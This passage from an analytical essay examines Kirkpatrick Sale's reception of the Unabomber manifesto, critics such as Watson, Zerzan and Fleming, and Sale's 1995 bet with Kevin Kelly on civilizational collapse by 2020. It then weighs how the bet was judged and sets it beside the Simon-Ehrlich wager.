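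Her phrase about the violent arm is wrong in a more basic way, because it implies that both men belonged to one movement. Fleming (2024) examined Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*. An essay Kaczynski wrote in 1972 already contains many of the manifesto's main ideas, and he began bombing in 1978, two years before Sale published *Human Scale*.

Kaczynski's murders are not evidence against the beliefs he shared with Sale. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen rejects Kaczynski's theory, but argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019) that ideas are not worthless merely because they motivate violence. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who called the bombings murderous and "criminally insane" but reluctantly admitted that he saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning. Kaczynski had argued, for example, that a new technology seems sensible to adopt because it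 solves an immediate problem, even when a long series of such choices leads to an outcome nobody wanted.

It is fair to blame a philosophy for violence that follows from it, and Moen thinks Kaczynski's violence followed from his values. Kaczynski counted the harms of technology and ignored its benefits. He wrote that primitive people could accept the risk of disease stoically, but he did not recommend stoicism to people who suffer from bureaucracy or pollution. If industrial life contains almost nothing of value, then nearly any amount of destruction is justified to end it. Sale's values lean in this direction, but he at least weighed the benefits of medicine against its harms, and someone who does that can still reject a method of ending industrial life as too harmful.

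### Responsibility for praising the text

Even if Sale was right to agree with the manifesto, he may have been wrong to praise it. Kaczynski wrote that he had killed people to get his message before the public, so anyone who recommended it gave him part of what he had killed for. Moen has the same worry about his own article. He answers that Kaczynski's ideas are already widely known, and that the worst outcome would be for people to know them without ever seeing careful criticism.

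Sale could give much the same answer. *Time* had already run a cover story about the Unabomber's ideas in August, and Sale's review contained plenty of criticism. But he wished the manifesto's central idea had more influence. After assuring editors that the manifesto was too dull to work as propaganda, he wrote that this was "a shame", because its main point was so important.

Later events have made that wish look worse. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* reports that Anders Breivik, the far-right terrorist who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarized the manifesto. The gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 copied its criticisms of leftists. Respectable admirers now separate the man from his ideas much as Sale did. The television host Tucker Carlson called Kaczynski a "bad person, but a smart analysis" in 2021, according to The Irish Times'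 *'His concerns seem prescient in retrospect'* (2023). Sale bears little responsibility for any of this, because the newspapers published the manifesto without waiting for his advice and the idea he called crucial was about industry, not leftists.

Sale did benefit from the case. Glendinning, in *interview with a luddite*, recalls that requests for interviews came quickly while the Unabomber was in the news, and that Sale's history of a defeated English rebellion received more attention than it otherwise would have. He is unlikely to have planned this, since he had written the book before anyone outside the investigation saw the manifesto. The publicity probably also meant that many people first heard of his ideas alongside a murderer's.

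### Watson and Zerzan

Watson, another opponent of industrial society, called Kaczynski "more a symptom of crisis than any model for response" in a Detroit paper that had criticized technology for years. He considered most of the victims little more than bystanders. He argued that only majorities can change a society, and that a campaign to destabilize it would drive frightened people to the state for protection. Kaczynski had warned that people would one day depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Watson replied that people already depended on machines that much, and that Kaczynski was therefore recommending suicide. The same reply applies to Sale, who was counting on the machines to fail suddenly, though he did not want to turn them off by force.

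Watson would neither condemn nor condone the bomber. He pointed out that General Colin Powell had overseen far more deaths in the Gulf War and received parades and a pension. The comparison may show that governments get away with more killing than individuals do, but it is no reason to withhold judgment on either.

Watson sympathized with the neo-Luddites, but not much with Sale as their representative. He thought the press had made Sale an official spokesman, and that smashing a computer on stage was feeble compared with the Luddites' collective raids. He considered Sale's review of the manifesto one of the better discussions in the press, though peevish and sometimes inaccurate. He was angry at Sale for guessing that *Fifth Estate* had influenced the bomber more than any other publication. Sale offered no evidence, and he made the guess while the FBI was investigating radical environmentalists.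 Watson's colleagues checked their subscription list and found no sign of the bomber.

Fleming gives the guess no support either. He traces Kaczynski's critique of technology mainly to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and his ideas about human nature to popular science, including that of the zoologist Desmond Morris. Sale had criticized Kaczynski for not citing Ellul and other modern critics of technology, but Kaczynski had read Ellul closely and borrowed from him without saying so.

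John Zerzan, the anarcho-primitivist, was much warmer toward Kaczynski. Zerzan (1995), in *Whose Unabomber?*, found "a glint of hope" in the appearance of someone who challenged the foundations of modern society. But he objected that Kaczynski's goal was too limited, because abolishing industry would leave war, religion, the state and the subjection of women in place. Zerzan thought that humanity had gone wrong by taking up farming and that civilization itself had to be abolished. At the time, this position was more extreme than Sale's.

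Zerzan also objected that mail bombs are "too random" because they could easily kill the wrong people, such as children or mail carriers. He compared the scientists and engineers to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organized deportations to the death camps, and asked whether it was really unethical to try to stop them. He did not discuss Sale or the neo-Luddites as a group, and he left the manifesto's arguments for another occasion. Any charge of making the killings respectable therefore fits Zerzan much better than Sale, who examined and criticized the manifesto and did not suggest that anyone deserved to be bombed.

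### Whether Kaczynski cared about nature

Sale also denied that Kaczynski was an environmentalist. He wrote that Kaczynski's appeal to nature was purely utilitarian, "like adding another little mechanism to your bomb to make sure it works". Fleming quotes this remark in the *American Political Science Review*, where he asks whether Kaczynski is an exception to the rule that environmentalists do not kill people. The answer matters because Kaczynski carried out three of the only four fatal attacks found in one survey of 11,562 illegal acts associated with the environmental and animal rights movements.

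Fleming rejects Sale's suspicion that the manifesto's talk of nature was insincere. In 1969, long before he had readers to win over, Kaczynski wrote to the Wilderness Society that growing recreational use would bring wild areas under human control. He developed the idea in a 1979 essay, "Progress Versus Wilderness", which drew on the environmental historian Roderick Nash. In his journal, Kaczynski wrote that he littered and poached and did not believe in worshiping nature. Prosecutors used this passage against him, but Fleming argues that it fits his idea of wildness, which meant freedom from organized society rather than untouched scenery. Sale had none of these papers in 1995, so he could only guess at Kaczynski's motives from the manifesto.

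Yet Fleming agrees with Sale that Kaczynski was not an environmentalist, and concludes that he was an anti-technology terrorist. Others disagree, including Barnett (2015), whose *20 Years Later* describes the manifesto's rhetoric as radical environmentalist. Fleming traces the environmentalist label partly to conservative commentators of the mid-1990s, who used it to embarrass their opponents. One of them compared the manifesto to a book by Vice President Al Gore. Kaczynski took almost none of his main ideas from environmentalists, and he wrote to the activist group Earth First! hoping to turn its members against technology as such. Radical environmentalists tend to see nature as cooperative, while Kaczynski saw a violent struggle for survival and used it to justify his own violence.

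Kaczynski admitted that a rational plan might someday solve environmental problems, but he would still have wanted to destroy the industrial system, because a well-managed planet would not be wild or free. Such a plan would remove the main harm Sale attributed to industry and most of his reason for expecting a collapse.

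## The bet that civilization would collapse by 2020

In *Rebels Against the Future*, Sale gave industrial civilization "not more than a few decades" but named no year. Kelly wanted a checkable forecast, so in their 1995 interview he asked how people would know, 25 years later, whether Sale had been right. Sale offered three measures, which Elon University preserves in his own words.

Sale's first prediction was an economic collapse that would make the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless and cause upheaval many times worse than the Depression. The second was a rebellion of the poor, perhaps a fifth of society, against the rich, and of poor nations against wealthy ones. The third was that environmental damage would make Australia unlivable because of the ozone hole, and Africa south of the Sahara unlivable because of new diseases uncovered by deforestation. Sale then added a much looser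 phrase, "environmental catastrophes on a significant scale".

Kelly pulled out a $1,000 check made out to William Patrick, who had edited both men's books. According to Elon University's record, he bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close to the kind of disaster you describe". He defined that disaster as "a convergence" of the failure of the world's currencies, major fighting between the rich and the poor, and "environmental disasters of some significant size". Sale wrote a check of his own. Both men said they hoped Kelly was right.

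In his 2019 CounterPunch essay *2020*, Sale wrote that he had given "absolutely no thought as to when" the collapse would come and "blurted out" 2020 because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. He also suspected that Kelly had planned from the start to maneuver him into a bet. Sale did not derive the year from his theory, so it is weak evidence about the theory. But 25 years is a reasonable reading of "a few decades", and Sale spent much of the next 25 years defending the date.

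### Three scorings

By late 2020, Kelly no longer thought the result was obvious, and he and Sale left the decision to Patrick, who ruled on December 31. Kelly published the ruling with his own defense. The blogger Rad Geek scored the bet again in *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021). Rad Geek is fond of Sale as a thinker but had no patience with his conduct over the bet.

| Disaster | Patrick, the judge | Kelly | Rad Geek |
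|---|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | Kelly's round | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| War between rich and poor | Toss-up, with an edge to Sale | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Environmental disaster | Sale's round | Half true | Did not happen |

The three scorers disagreed partly because they applied different tests. Patrick, who used Kelly's short wording, listed fires, floods, melting ice, the worst hurricane season and the warmest year on record, and concluded that the world was at least "close to" environmental disaster. On conflict between rich and poor, he weighed the huge economic gains in China and India against the long wars in Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia, the protests against the police, and the armed supporters of Donald Trump.

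Kelly used Sale's longer description instead. Australia and Africa were still livable, so the only credit he gave Sale was half a point for the loose phrase at the end, citing overfishing, melting ice and Covid-19. Rad Geek asked whether each disaster had brought industrial civilization close to crumbling, a stricter test than the one in the bet.

Kelly's scoring is the most defensible, because he had bet against "the kind of disaster you describe", and Sale had just described it. By that description, Patrick was too generous to Sale, since marches against police violence and voters carrying rifles are not a rebellion of the poorest fifth of society. But Kelly's memory of the terms had shifted in his own favor. In a history of betting that he contributed to *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), he gave the third disaster as environmental problems "that render whole continents unlivable",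 and left out the looser phrase for which Sale later received his half point.

Patrick called himself an originalist and rested his decision on two phrases. "Not even close" helped Sale, because it meant the world only had to come close to collapse. But "convergence" meant that all three disasters had to be close at once, which helped Kelly. The Dow was above 30,000 and the leading currencies were sound, so economic disaster was not close and Kelly won. Patrick called the result "a squeaker", but Sale would have lost the bet even if he had won both of the other rounds outright. Kelly admitted that "close" was a poor word to bet on because its meaning is arbitrary.

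### The odds of a convergence

Requiring three disasters instead of one seems to have made the bet harder for Sale to win. If the disasters were independent and each had a 50 percent chance of happening by 2020, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). For an even chance of winning, Sale would have needed each disaster to be about 79 percent likely.

In the extreme case where one cause makes all three happen together or not at all, the chance of a convergence is 50 percent. It cannot be higher, because a combination of events is never more likely than its least likely part.

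Kelly's wording was fair to Sale, whose theory implies something near this extreme. In CounterPunch, Sale wrote that the crises are so tightly connected that "a failure at one point will bring failures at several others", and he expected the economic collapse to set off the rebellion of the poor.

This also means the result counts against more than Sale's choice of year. If the environment was as close to disaster as Patrick thought while the currencies were still sound, then the two were less closely connected than Sale believed. The pandemic was an even better test. It closed businesses around the world and put millions of people out of work, yet the dollar, the yen and the euro held most of their value. Sale could answer that damage takes time to pass from one system to another, but he never estimated how long.

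### Sale's later forecasts

Sale had already repeated his forecast in more detail in Resilience's *Imperial Entropy* (2005). He argued that empires fall through environmental damage, economic meltdown, military overstretch and dissent at home, and that some combination of these would bring down the American empire "within the next 15 years or so". He expected world oil production to peak within a year or two. He also thought that within a few years oil states would abandon the dollar for the euro and China would let its currency float, leaving the United States bankrupt.

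Some of this came close to happening. China loosened the yuan's tie to the dollar that July. Conventional oil production peaked around 2005, according to Ecosophia's *Fifth Wednesday Post*. But oil states kept selling mostly in dollars, American drillers opened up shale oil, and the United States stayed solvent. Sale was fairly good at spotting strains but much worse at judging their consequences.

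When Turner asked him in 2007 whether the bet was wishful thinking, Sale said it came from a philosophy he called "collapsism". He admitted that he would like to see the American empire fall, because he saw no other way to save the planet, but he insisted that he had based the bet on "cold, analytic thinking". That may be true of his belief in a collapse, but it cannot be true of the date if he blurted it out.

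By 2019 Sale was gathering evidence for a book. His CounterPunch essay cites the ten hottest years on record, all since 2005, 65 countries at war, nearly 300 million immigrants and a global debt of $247 trillion. He conceded that "the collapse hasn't come yet" but thought it did not seem impossible. The temperature record is solid evidence of a worsening climate, but the number of immigrants is weaker evidence of political collapse, because most people who move abroad do so for work or family, not to escape a war.

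Sale also changed his original forecast when he retold it. He recalled predicting that global warming, as well as ozone loss, would make parts of the world unlivable, and that melting ice would release old diseases. The passage at Elon University mentions neither warming nor ice. The change makes his forecast look more accurate, since the planet has warmed while the ozone layer has begun to recover.

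Sale's short book on the bet, *The Collapse of 2020* (Sale 2020), appeared on January 30, 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency. In it, he repeats the story of how he picked the year. *Will Kirkpatrick Sale's Collapse of 2020 Come True?*, a friendly review from the Mises Institute, reports that he had moved the date to 2030. Sale found political collapse under way in 43 percent of the world's nations, and his examples included Brexit, the election of Trump and the protests in Poland and Hong Kong. Counting a vote to leave the European Union as collapse sets a much lower standard than Sale did in 1995.

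### Refusing the ruling

Sale rejected Patrick's decision. Slashdot's *A 25-Year-Old Bet Comes Due* quotes him as writing, "I cannot accept that I lost." He argued that the "clear trajectory of disasters" had brought the world much closer to his prediction, and he compared the collapse to a slow avalanche that finally buries the whole village. He may have been readier to concede a year earlier. A reader's comment on Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's 25-year bet with a neo-Luddite has been decided* quotes his book as saying "let me just admit that I was wrong", although a comment is weak evidence of a book's contents.

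Rad Geek replied that the bet was about how people would be living in 2020, not how worried they would be about 2050 or 2100. This correctly answers the argument from trajectory. A patient whose blood pressure rises every year is closer to a stroke than before, but has not had one. Kelly's careless phrase "not even close" did make closeness relevant, but being closer to collapse than in 1995 does not mean being close to it. The avalanche comparison is also weak because almost any bad year fits a collapse that is slow and always in progress, whereas in 1995 Sale named things that anyone could have seen, such as worthless money and an empty Australia.

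Sale's replies match two of the defenses that the psychologist Philip Tetlock described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. When events went against them, some experts said they had been almost right, and some said only their timing was off. Sale used the first defense when he refused the ruling and the second when he moved the date to 2030. Tetlock thought such defenses could be true, since some forecasts do come true a few years late, but he distrusted them because experts rarely applied the same doubts to forecasts that had succeeded.

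### A prize in worthless dollars

Sale could win only if the dollar collapsed or nearly did, which would make his winnings almost worthless, but if he lost he would owe real money. He had almost nothing to gain however confident he was, so his acceptance does not measure his confidence as a bet normally would. According to CounterPunch, he reasoned at the time that if he was right "nobody is going to win a bet in 2020", and that if he was wrong the dollar would not be worth much anyway. He was partly right on the second point, because the dollar lost about two-fifths of its value to ordinary inflation between 1995 and 2020.

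Kelly could have solved the problem by paying Sale in 1995 and asking for a larger sum back if civilization was still standing in 2020. Sale could then have used the money while it was worth something. Instead, he risked about all he had in his checking account for the sake of his reputation. The same interview contains better evidence of his sincerity. When Kelly asked how certain he was, Sale said he had suggested to his daughters, then in their twenties, that having children would be a mistake (Elon University keeps a record of the exchange).

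After the ruling, Kelly offered Sale double or nothing on the state of the world in 2045, and Sale did not accept. His not accepting is weak evidence of what he expected, because he was 83 and would have been 108 when the bet was settled.

### Human capacity or slow decline

Kelly argued that Sale had misjudged people's capacity to deal with problems. His main evidence was the pandemic, when billions of people changed their behavior at once and scientists produced vaccines in less than a year. The ozone layer is a better example, but Kelly gave it little attention. In 1987, eight years before Sale predicted that the ozone hole would make Australia unlivable, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They kept the agreement, and the danger receded.

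Climate change fits Kelly's explanation less well. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1995 and 2020. Civilization survived without solving the problem, which suggests that the harm came more slowly than Sale expected.

John Michael Greer, who has written about industrial decline since 2006, agreed with Sale in Ecosophia's *The Last Years of Progress* that material growth cannot go on forever. But he thought Sale took a "further, fatal step" by assuming that this meant a crash soon. Greer pointed to *The Limits to Growth*, a computer study of the world economy from the early 1970s. In its standard run, resources dwindle, population and food supply rise and fall gradually, and industrial production is still higher in 2050 than in 1950. Greer credited Sale with one and a half of the three disasters he had predicted, and expected a long, uneven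 decline.

Greer is right that the existence of a limit to growth is not enough to predict when growth will stop or how fast things will get worse afterward. His evidence for a decline is less convincing. He wrote that the world had followed the standard run fairly exactly, but up to about 2020 that run mostly shows growth, as do the study's more hopeful runs, so a good match so far cannot show that the decline will follow. *The Limits to Growth*, by Donella Meadows and her colleagues, also describes the pattern in the standard run as "overshoot and collapse", which is less gentle than Greer makes it sound.

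Greer also complained that in such bets optimists always dare pessimists to name a date, never the reverse. He imagined Sale asking Kelly when the world would have commercial fusion power and 500 people living permanently in space. If Kelly had said 2020, he would have lost. Greer's point about failed promises is fair, but his claim about bets is mistaken. In 2002 Kelly helped start the Long Bets Foundation, which records public wagers and sends the winnings to charity. Baer and colleagues report that one of its first bettors, the publisher Jason Epstein, staked $1,000 on shops printing more than half of all books on demand by 2010, which did not happen.

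### Simon and Ehrlich

In the best-known wager between an optimist and a pessimist, the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon in 1980 that the prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten would rise over the next ten years. The prices fell, and Simon won. Kelly later wrote that this small bet had transformed the environmental movement by casting doubt on the idea of scarcity.

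Later work suggests that people read too much into the Simon–Ehrlich bet. In 2024, Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data reran it over different decades and found that Simon would have won some and Ehrlich others, according to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*. *Better lucky than good* analyzes the wager as if Simon had sold Ehrlich's metals short, a trade that profits when prices fall. On this analysis, Ehrlich could have improved his chances by building the portfolio more carefully.

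Metal prices rise and fall, so the choice of years can decide who wins a bet on them. Sale, however, would have lost with any date between 1995 and 2020, because the world's leading currencies did not become worthless in any of those years, including 2008, when the banking system came close to failing.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon their own bets that various environmental trends would get worse over the next decade. Simon refused, because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare. According to a study that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won the bet on fertile cropland, since the population grew so much between 1994 and 2004 that the amount per person must have fallen. Yet farmers raised their yields, and the world produced more food per person with less land, so the trend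 did not bring the hunger that would have made it a disaster. Sale likewise listed worsening trends without showing that they had led to disaster.

### Kelly's forecasts for 2045

When Kelly offered a second bet, he forecast that by 2045 poverty and war between nations would be rare, a middle-class life would be the norm, renewable sources would supply most of the world's energy, and people would live longer.

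The early results are mixed. In 2025 the World Bank estimated that about a tenth of humanity lived in extreme poverty. Average life expectancy was a little over 73 years, slightly higher than before the pandemic. Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity, but fossil fuels still supplied most of its energy. Russia was in the fourth year of its full-scale war against Ukraine. Kelly did not say how little poverty or war would count as "rare", so anyone who checks his forecasts in 2045 will struggle with that word as Patrick did with "close".
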